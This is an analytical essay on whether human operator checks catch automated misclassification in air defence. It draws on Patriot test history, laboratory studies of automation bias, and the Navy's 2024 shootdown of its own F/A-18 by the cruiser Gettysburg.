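Patriot had engaged the wrong targets in at least two Pentagon exercises before the 2003 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. In one, in March 2000, it targeted friendly aircraft twice. After the shootdowns, Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing office, said the radar was excellent and should be able to tell an aircraft from a missile, but he was less sure that the software used the radar's information properly.

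The errors continued after the Army changed its procedures. Hawley wrote in January 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 "still occur" in operational tests of new Patriot software. They were most common when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not seen or trained for. This fits his earlier warning against training crews only on the two shootdowns.

Hawley does not say how many incidents occurred or which builds they involved. He also does not separate cases in which a crew fired from those in which somebody caught a software error, although the two would have opposite implications for operator checks. DOT&E's findings support part of his account.

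In developmental ground tests of build 6.5, DOT&E recorded incidents in which Patriot misclassified targets, engaged some it should not have, and failed to engage some real targets. In similar tests of build 8 in 2015, using mostly simulated targets, Patriot still misclassified some targets and sometimes chose the wrong interceptor, such as a PAC-3 against an enemy aircraft. DOT&E gives no rates, so these results do not show whether classification improved between the two builds. But twelve years after the shootdowns, crews still could not assume that a label on the console was correct.

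Hawley's remark about the script is also relevant to how well a test predicts performance in war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crews make a mistake in 1% of the situations they have rehearsed and in 20% of those they have not. If 5% of a test's events are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is about 2%. If half the events in a real campaign are unfamiliar, the same crews' overall error rate is about 10%. A test made up mainly of familiar events can therefore make a crew look much safer than it will be in combat.

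### Conditions the tests left out

DOT&E knew the tests lacked some of the conditions that had mattered in 2003. After studying early data from the war, it suggested testing Patriot in large exercises with other services and allies, using many types of aircraft, sensors and weapons. Such exercises would come close to reproducing the air traffic over Iraq and the confusion over who was tracking what. The Army later tested Patriot with some outside systems, but the recommendation was still open at the end of 2017.

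The simulators could also show a crew a friendly aircraft, but for several years they could not fully reproduce a transponder that failed to answer, which was the first thing that went wrong in the Tornado shootdown. In 2006 DOT&E told the Army to upgrade the simulators to model IFF equipment and electronic jamming. The recommendation was still open after the build 6.5 test in 2010, though it no longer appeared among the open items in 2013.

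The Army had even more difficulty finding a realistic anti-radiation missile target, the type of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. DOT&E wanted a live flight test against one, partly to check whether the computer models represented such missiles correctly. The Army obtained a suitable target through the Navy, but that target went to a higher-priority project. A test was planned for December 2007, but DOT&E was still asking for one in 2013. In 2016 the Army postponed the test again, to 2021, because no target was available.

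If simulated anti-radiation missiles fly differently from real ones, test results may be misleading about both friendly fire and missed missiles. Software and crews could score well by noticing differences between missiles and friendly jets that will not exist in combat. Tighter classification criteria might then protect friendly jets in the simulator but still let a real missile reach the radar.

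It was also hard to surprise the crews. In 2013 and 2017, DOT&E asked the Army to launch live targets without warning at some point within a long period. A crew that knows roughly when a target will appear can prepare for it. In the cyber-attack phase of the build 6.5 test, the soldiers similarly knew the attack was coming, and DOT&E considered the data on their responses biased.

Over the same period, DOT&E also asked for test units with a normal mix of skill. An unusually strong or weak crew can skew the results. The build 7 unit had lost experienced people, so Patriot probably performed worse than it would have with an average crew. A unit that has spent months preparing for a test may do better than one that has just arrived in a war zone.

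### The new command network and radar

Since build 8, much of the Army's testing has been of systems that will work alongside Patriot or replace parts of it. The most important for operator checks is the Integrated Battle Command System, which connects radars, launchers and command posts in one network. A crew can use data from several radars, including the smaller Sentinel, a different type of radar, and this could help the crew spot a false track.

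In an early test of this network in 2016, soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the authorities responsible for identifying tracks and approving engagements. DOT&E called this coordination "a key function in air defense" and blamed the problem on immature software and the network's limited ability to work across several levels of command. Patriot's rules after 2003 depended on this kind of coordination. The network also failed every six to eight hours on average, although the Army was supposed to reach 31 hours between failures before starting the test.

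The Army tested the system again, on a larger scale, from August 2021 to October 2022, using live aircraft, simulated battles and three missile firings. Because of known software faults, it split the main part of the test into two phases. DOT&E planned to judge how well the system defended against attack only from the second phase, after the developers had made corrections. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* states that evaluators examined identification, training and soldiers' ability to operate the system. DOT&E put the results in a classified report in March 2023, and the Army received approval for full production the next month. The public record therefore does not show whether the coordination problem of 2016 had gone away.

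Simulator problems have limited later tests. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* describes the first of a planned series of annual Army test campaigns, held in November 2023. It used only one new radar, one command post and four simulated Patriot launchers, and nobody from outside the Army's air and missile defence community took part. DOT&E judged the test inadequate to assess the equipment's effectiveness because the computer models of the new radar were immature and had not passed the required checks. Its assessment of the command network therefore remained the one in the classified 2023 report.

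The soldiers in the 2023 campaign came from a battalion that the Army had designated to test the new network. Using experienced soldiers is sensible for finding faults, because they can recognise when something is wrong, but it makes the results a poorer guide to how an ordinary battalion, with its usual turnover, would perform.

The same battalion took part in a further test that began in June 2025. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reported that the battalion's soldiers shot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles under contested conditions on 2 October. The intercepts were demanding, but they tested the ability to hit real targets, not to avoid hitting friendly ones. Faults in the simulation had delayed the start of the test, and part of it had to be repeated. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Army expected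 to finish in early 2026, after which DOT&E would again issue its assessment in a classified report.

Patriot's new radar is at an earlier stage. Its three faces cover 360 degrees instead of one sector. The Army tested three prototypes between July and December 2024. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* concludes that the radar was "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and pack away. The test gave some insight into how well it performs against aircraft and cruise missiles, but those results are classified.

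DOT&E could not assess the new radar's performance against ballistic missiles or its ability to survive anti-radiation missiles, because DOT&E rejected the Army's approval of the simulation for this test. When Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, it had misclassified them as these two types of missile. The Army still plans to send two specially configured radars to Guam before the radar's main operational test, so crews there may have to learn about some of its classification errors while on duty.

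### The comparison nobody has published

Testing the added checks would require comparing the same system with and without them, and DOT&E's public summaries describe no such test. The Army could run one safely in simulation by giving similar crews identical battles, some under the 2003 rules and others with Weapon Safe and approval from higher command. Evaluators would then compare how many mistaken shots each group took and how many missiles it missed.

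DOT&E judged build 8 to be at least as good as build 7, but that comparison combines changes in software, equipment, crews and test conditions, so it can't isolate the effect of the human check. If crews had made fewer mistaken shots with build 8, the reason might have been better IFF rather than a better human check.

DOT&E found side-by-side tests useful for the F/A-18E/F fighter, the Longbow Apache helicopter and the Stryker armoured vehicle. But the Army decided against directly comparing a new Sentinel radar with the older model in a test planned for early 2026, even though an older radar would be at the test site.

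The comparison would have to be large. Suppose crews without the added checks fire at 10% of mislabelled friendly aircraft, and crews with them fire at 5%. Evaluators would need about 430 mislabelled aircraft under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if a few crews handled many aircraft each, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Live firings could not supply that many, since the whole build 8 test used five live targets. A simulator could, over many short battles, but evaluators would have to mix the mislabelled aircraft with real threats and ordinary traffic so that crews did not learn to expect a false label.

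DOT&E's classified reports may contain counts of mistaken shots from past tests. Those counts would show how often crews still fired at friendly aircraft in those scenarios. But if every crew in a test worked under the same rules, even a complete count would not show how many more friendly aircraft they would have shot down without the added checks.

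## How often people catch a machine's mistake: arithmetic and laboratory experiments

In laboratory experiments, psychologists give people an automated aid, make it fail on purpose, and count how many of its errors people accept under different conditions. The public record of Patriot's tests contains no such comparison. None of the experiments below used air defence crews, and many used students, so their results don't transfer directly to Patriot. But they measure the share of errors people catch, and that share gives a way to estimate how many aircraft a check would save.

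### What a catch rate buys

The expected number of friendly aircraft that a force fires at by mistake is the product of three numbers:

*wrongful engagements = friendly flights × false-classification rate × (1 − catch rate)*

The false-classification rate is the chance that a friendly flight appears on the console as a target that qualifies for engagement. The real rates are not public, so this example assumes one in 10,000, and the catch rates below are also illustrative. In a war like that of 2003, with 41,000 friendly flights and nine real missiles, that rate would produce 4.1 false alarms. Adding the nine real missiles makes 13.1 alarms, of which about 31% are false.

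| Catch rate | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of none in the whole war |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 | 4% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 13% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 81% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. Even if operators stop four false alarms in five, the force is more likely than not to fire at one or more friendly aircraft.

Nobody can work out the catch rate from the number of accidents. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 2003. The model predicts about that many if the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 and crews caught half the errors, or if it misclassified one in 1,000 and crews caught 95%. The Army had more to gain from better checks in the first case and from better software in the second.

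Operators who reject false targets will sometimes reject real ones too. If they wrongly hold fire on 5% of real missiles, 0.45 of the nine get through on average. With 90 missiles, the same error rate lets 4.5 through, although the number of false alarms stays at 4.1. Raising the catch rate from 20% to 80% saves about 2.5 aircraft in either war, so the check can be worthwhile when there are nine missiles but not when there are 90.

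A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of wrongful holds. An operator who tossed a coin for every target would catch half of the false alarms but also let half of the missiles through. People add judgement only if they stop a larger share of false targets than of real ones. If they catch 80% of false alarms and wrongly hold fire on 5% of missiles, they fire at 0.8 friendly aircraft and about 8.6 missiles, so the share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft falls from 31% to about 9%.

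### Why a second person adds less than expected

Suppose one operator catches half of the system's false classifications. If a second operator is equally good, works independently and can also stop a shot, the two together catch 75%.

Two operators in the same shelter do not check independently, because they look at the same data. Suppose 40% of false targets look entirely normal on the display, so nobody relying on it can catch them. An operator who catches half of all errors must then catch five-sixths of the visible ones. The second operator catches most of the visible errors the first misses but none of the hidden ones, so together they catch only 58% of all errors.

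Two operators can lose even that gain if they rely on each other. If each relaxes a little because a colleague is also watching, and catches 60% of the visible errors instead of 83%, the pair catches about 50% of all errors, no more than one attentive person would catch alone.

In general, the share of errors that two equally good checkers both miss is *m² + ρm(1 − m)*, where *m* is the share each misses alone and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The second person helps a great deal if *ρ* is zero, meaning their misses are unrelated, but adds nothing if *ρ* is one, because they then miss exactly the same errors. In the example with the shared display, *ρ* is about two-thirds before either operator relaxes.

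A second veto can also hold back more real missiles. If each operator independently refuses 5% of them, the pair refuses almost 10%.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes an experiment that tested pairs directly. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. An automated aid alerted them when a gauge entered the red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

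The aid failed to announce six events, and six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either number.

The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. A partner with nothing else to do might have helped more, but the second operator in a control station also has other duties. There is also evidence that people try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

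For Patriot, this suggests choosing a second checker who has information from another sensor, as the E-3's crew did in 2003.

### Why people follow wrong advice

In another of Skitka's experiments, 80 students each dealt with 100 events over eight simulated flights, some with the aid and some without it. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students using it obeyed an average of 3.92 of them, so they caught about 35%. Almost a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one person obeyed none.

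The participants followed most of the aid's mistakes, even though they thought it was wrong more often than it was. On average they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can accept that a system makes mistakes and still not check the instruction in front of them. That is a problem for what Hawley considered perhaps the most important change in the Army's reforms, the acceptance that Patriot is not always right.

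The aid still prevented more errors than it caused. Students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka then asked whether people overlook the contradicting evidence or see it and dismiss it. Seventy students read about an aircraft with an engine problem, in which the computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Overall the students showed no preference for the computer, and their choices followed the stated reliabilities. Skitka took this as evidence that people in the simulator had obeyed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the instruments.

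If that is right, it should help to tell operators how reliable a label is and show them the contradicting evidence beside it. But the students in this experiment had no time pressure and did not have to search for anything. Patriot operators have to collect the facts from several displays, and nobody can tell them exactly how reliable a label is for an aircraft on an unusual flight path.

Some people check a machine's advice and still follow it when it is wrong. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey at the Berlin Institute of Technology, 23 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could open other readings to check its diagnosis. The aid gave no wrong diagnosis for 13 faults. When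 it then gave a wrong one, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. About four-fifths of those students had not fully checked the diagnosis. The rest had opened every reading they needed to disprove it and ordered the repair anyway.

The students who caught the error had already checked more carefully when the aid was right. Over the first nine faults, they opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis. An air defence unit could record how often operators open a track's speed and height on ordinary days, and so find out which crews rarely check before a false classification occurs.

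### Which remedies worked

Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested three ways of briefing the students. Some heard that they could check the aid's instructions, some heard that they must, and some heard an explanation of the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

Neither the order to check nor the prompt significantly reduced errors, but the explanation did. Students who received it obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary training, so they caught about 57% rather than 36%. In the model, that difference would reduce wrongful engagements from 2.6 to 1.8. The gain is useful, but these students still obeyed more than two in five wrong instructions, and the explanation did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

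The prompt's failure suggests that a consent step such as Weapon Safe may not by itself make operators examine a label, although operators cannot skip the consent step the way students could ignore the prompt.

Making people answerable for their decisions has produced mixed results. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes simulated flights by students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposing accountability on pilots in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. That is another reason to doubt the value of the reprimand the Army's board recommended after the F/A-18 loss.

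Experiencing failures changed people's behaviour more than being warned about them, but only for the kind of failure they had experienced. All the students in the Berlin experiment heard that the aid could fail. During practice, half of them also saw it miss two faults out of ten. In the test, these students looked at about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them failed to notice, compared with 80% of the others.

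The second time the aid missed a fault, the two groups did about equally well. The group without practice had learned from one real failure what the other group had learned from practice. In a war, that first failure might lead to the loss of an aircraft.

People who had practised with missed faults accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as the other group. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large difference, but an earlier one by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper fits the same pattern. According to Bahner and colleagues, people in that experiment were exposed to wrong diagnoses during practice, and afterwards they checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when it reported nothing.

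People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. Both shootdowns in 2003 followed a false missile symbol, so crews need practice with false symbols. Exercises in which Patriot fails to detect a real missile are unlikely to prepare them for this. Practice with misclassified jets may not prepare them for false tracks either, though neither experiment tested a distinction that fine.

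In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. The crew that had shot down Lieutenant White's jet held its fire at fifteen apparent missiles the next day, which is consistent with this finding.

The table puts the remedies in order, from those that improved decisions to those that changed nothing measurable.

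| Remedy | Effect on checking | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the two kinds of automation error (Skitka) | Not measured separately | Fewer wrong instructions obeyed; unannounced events missed as often |
| Practice in which the aid misses faults (Bahner and colleagues) | More when the aid is silent | Far fewer people overlooked its first missed fault; wrong diagnosis accepted as often |
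| Practice with wrong diagnoses (Manzey, Bahner and Hueper) | More thorough checks of diagnoses | Unclear |
| Feeling accountable (Mosier and colleagues) | More | Fewer errors, but the feeling may not be the cause |
| Accountability imposed on pilots (Mosier and colleagues) | No demonstrated gain | No significant change |
| An order to check, a "Verify" prompt or a second person (Skitka) | Not measured separately | No significant change |

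Parasuraman and Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because the explanation reduced one kind of error by about a third and did not change the other.

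Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. Such outside information may also help Patriot crews, but they would need it before the alarm because they have much less time to study a track than radiologists have to study an image.

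### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

The experiments closest to air defence ask people to identify aircraft with the help of advice that may be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and Horowitz had run the same test in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. The new study compares the cadets with 702 of those adults, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

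Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which some features were hard or impossible to see. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

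In the nine-country survey, people with some background in AI, but not a great deal, were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

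Half of the advice was correct, so switching was often right. These percentages therefore show how readily people deferred and can't be used as catch rates. They do suggest a risk that short courses on AI might make wary beginners more trusting, like the middle group, but this is a guess because the survey did not follow anyone through a course.

In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, West Point cadets switched their answers to match it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the young civilians.

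Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say that their design cannot prove it. The two groups were not randomly assigned, the cadets took part three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is hardly better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove the effect of so large a difference, and people who can recognise the aircraft have far less need to trust the adviser.

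Both groups accepted much less wrong advice than the students in the Chicago and Berlin experiments, possibly because they had to answer before seeing the advice and so already had a judgement of their own to defend. A Patriot operator normally sees the software's label from the start. Asking operators to judge a track from its speed and height before the label appears might help them catch more of the software's mistakes, but it would add seconds to every engagement, even when the label is right.

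### Rejecting advice that is right

An operator can also err by rejecting correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that this was much more common than accepting wrong advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they counted 44% of the cadets' responses as rejections of correct advice and 4% as acceptances of wrong advice. For civilians, the figures were 45% and 9%.

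The 44% and 45% are probably too high. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who keeps a correct answer after hearing it confirmed has not rejected anything. The data are still useful for comparing the groups, and they show no sign that the cadets avoided wrong advice by becoming more stubborn in general, which would have been a poor trade-off for air defence.

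*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, also finds that a simple dislike of algorithms does not explain the evidence. The same person may follow one piece of advice too readily and dismiss the next.

Human intervention can lower safety as well as raise it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch from a carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably, and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. The computer's task there is narrow and well understood, unlike classifying every object in a crowded sky.

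Suppose that training crews to doubt the system raises their catch rate from 36% to 57%, as in Skitka's experiment, but also raises wrongful holds from 5% to 15%. In the model's 2003 example, the training would save 0.85 friendly aircraft and let through 0.9 more missiles.

### From students to Patriot crews

The differences between groups in these experiments are likely to apply to air defence better than the catch rates do. Rates such as 35% or 57% depend on the task, the display and how often the aid fails. But if an order to check does not help students who have reliable gauges, it probably does little for a crew with less information.

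The aids in these experiments failed often. Skitka's gave a wrong instruction or missed an event 12 times in 100, and the Berlin aid failed on three of 14 faults. In the 2003 example, false alarms make up 31% of all alarms, but they happen rarely. If each of the 13 alarms reached only one of the 62 batteries, about four in five batteries would go the whole month without any, and most crews that got a false alarm would be seeing their first.

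People are most likely to miss a machine's first failure. In the Berlin experiment, among students who had not seen the machine miss a fault during practice, the share who overlooked such a fault fell from 80% to 22% after one experience of it. Skitka's figures average over six wrong instructions per person, so they may overstate how many people would catch a wrong instruction if it were the only one they ever saw.

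More reliable software could make crews worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers halve Patriot's false-classification rate, cutting the false alarms from 4.1 to about two. If crews then relax and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, the expected number of wrongful engagements stays at 0.8.

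Expertise protects against automation's mistakes in some cases but not others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which AI advice misled radiologists reading mammograms, and the less experienced ones were apparently more likely to follow it. But it also cites a study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not announced. A veteran Patriot operator may know better what a ballistic missile's track looks like, but may also trust the system's labels more after years of seeing correct ones.

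The students also had advantages that Patriot crews lack. Skitka's participants knew that their gauges and map were always right, so they could check an instruction just by looking. A Patriot operator who doubts a label usually has to test it against data from the same radar. A student who ignored a correct instruction lost a point at most, while an operator who holds fire on a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it. None of these experiments reproduced that pressure to fire, and the pressure probably makes a false label harder to refuse than any of the catch rates suggest.

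## The inquiry into the Navy's shootdown of its own jet in 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the cruiser's strike group with drones and missiles, so its crew was under pressure that laboratory experiments leave out. The cruiser uses Aegis, which has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but the Navy has traditionally left more of the decision to fire to its sailors than the Army has to its soldiers. The shootdown is therefore a test, though only one, of an approach that relies on people.

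### Aegis and Patriot compared

Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a ship's radar to computers and missile launchers. The crew runs it from the combat information centre. Kahn and colleagues found that its functions closely match Patriot's. Both systems let the crew label tracks by hand or leave the labelling to the computer. The Aegis setting called Auto SM corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and Auto-Special to its automatic mode.

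Aegis crews may have more control than Patriot crews over which tasks they automate. They can switch on separate rules for sending IFF interrogations, labelling tracks and deleting false tracks, such as weather echoes. Hawley described Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

The larger difference is in how the Navy and the Army use these functions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. By 2002, the Army had made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy's staffing, doctrine and training as biased towards the human, and the Army's as biased towards the system.

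The comparison between Patriot and the cruiser's system shows that services with similar equipment can give people different roles, but it can't show which choice is safer. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave seconds for a decision, while many of the threats to a ship fly at the speed of an aircraft or slower. A cruiser also has far more people to share the work than Patriot's three-person control station. The two systems operate among different numbers of friendly aircraft, and neither has shot down enough of them for anyone to compare rates. Some of the evidence about the Navy comes from a 1991 training manual, and practice may have changed since.

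In their November 2024 study, published a month before the Gettysburg fired, Kahn and colleagues did not claim that the Navy's approach was safe. They cited the Vincennes, whose crew misinterpreted data that Aegis had recorded correctly.

### How friendly jets came to look like missiles

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, with names, punishments and many of the conclusions blacked out. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), a Military Times article on the 152-page document, gives the fullest timeline. The times below are in UTC; the cruiser fired in the early morning, Red Sea time.

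The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the Truman strike group, but had joined it in the Red Sea only on 18 December. At about 5 p.m. on the 21st, the carrier launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans had expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to voice concern. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official as saying that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

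As the jets returned, the cruiser's crew had little of the information that could have identified them. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship's IFF equipment and the radar on the E-2D, the carrier's early-warning aircraft, were also malfunctioning. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

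The Washington Times (2025) reported that the combat information centre was also changing shifts and that the incoming team did not know about the IFF malfunction. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. People aboard the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s then appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Unlike the Patriot software in the 2003 shootdowns, which showed the crew a missile symbol, the Gettysburg's computer did not identify the object, and people wrongly judged it to be hostile. They believed all the friendly jets were aboard the carrier, which would have meant that an unknown object flying towards it during a missile attack was probably hostile. The track's speed was also less useful for catching the mistake than it would have been if the track had been labelled a ballistic missile,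 because many anti-ship cruise missiles fly about as fast as a jet.

Investigators criticised sailors up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The sailors assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working and would have marked a friendly jet as friendly, so they trusted the absence of a friendly marking. This kind of automation bias is called an error of omission, and more human involvement in identifying tracks did not prevent it.

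### The shots

The Gettysburg launched the first missile at 11:25 p.m. Its target was an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. The two airmen saw the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both.

In the same minute, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track the group had been treating as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

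Ninety-two seconds after the first shot, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). The second jet's crew had just seen the first explode. The pilot switched on the afterburners, took hold of the ejection handle and told the weapons officer to wait one more second. The missile ran out of fuel, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The airmen credited their escape to the pilot's acceleration and the missile's lack of fuel, not to anyone aboard the cruiser.

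The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft, but did not fire after somebody in the ship yelled "abort". That person probably had more reason for doubt than anyone had before the first launch, because the warning had by then gone out over the radio. Still, this is a documented case of an operator check working in combat.

Investigators held the captain responsible for both shots and called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised the staff aboard the carrier. The battle watch captain, the officer running the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ reported that others called for a ceasefire, but that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*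 reports that investigators concluded the admiral should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

### What people in the strike group already knew

The investigators' most important finding for operator checks is that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The cruiser's team should have recognised the jets as friendly from "multiple data points", but the public version of the findings gives little detail about who had which information.

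Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. Eyer's informants said that at least one operator on the Gettysburg had received a correct encrypted IFF reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. By their account, the crew lost sight of the jet when they reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and labelled it a hostile missile when it reappeared. Another operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the aircraft was a friend, but not forcefully or persistently enough for the cruiser's crew to take notice.

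Eyer was not there and doesn't name these sources, so the individual episodes are less certain than the official findings. His technical account is better supported. He wrote that three kinds of message tended to get stuck in the Aegis software: IFF replies, the positions that aircraft report over Link 16, and reports of radar emissions. The official investigation later listed faults in the first two, and in how IFF data matched up with a separate network that ships use to share radar tracks.

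If Eyer is right, those messages came from different equipment but all passed through one program before reaching the people who had to decide, so a fault in that program could hide them all at once. A sailor who saw no IFF reply, no Link 16 position and no emissions report might have counted three independent signs of a hostile object when one fault had caused all three.

The same fault would have weakened an automatic safeguard. According to Station HYPO, Aegis interrogates a target's IFF before any missile launch and will not fire if it gets a correct reply. This check works only if the ship receives the reply. The ships also had orders that night to destroy anything they could not positively identify as friendly. Under such orders, a crew with a broken IFF receiver has a reason to shoot at friendly aircraft.

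The verdict on the captain relies partly on hindsight. Investigators judged his decision against the "totality of information available", which they had months to assemble. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in the combat information centre "was unable to help him regain it". A captain cannot use information that a sailor has but does not pass on. Even so, it is fair to judge a commander partly on whether the team shares information, and the investigators said that the captain could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and the crew's lack of proficiency.

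### Separating the causes

The equipment faults were old and widespread. Sailors described several kinds of intermittent IFF failure, including old data that stayed on the screen and encrypted replies that did not appear at all. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem affected the surface fleet, not just this cruiser. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but it also lists the radar and IFF malfunctions, and the investigation cites the "deficient condition" of these systems.

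The IFF's frequent failures did not make the crew more suspicious of it, because nobody properly reported the faults up the chain of command and the new shift did not know that the equipment was down. The students in the Berlin experiment did become more suspicious of a faulty aid, but they had experienced its failures themselves in practice.

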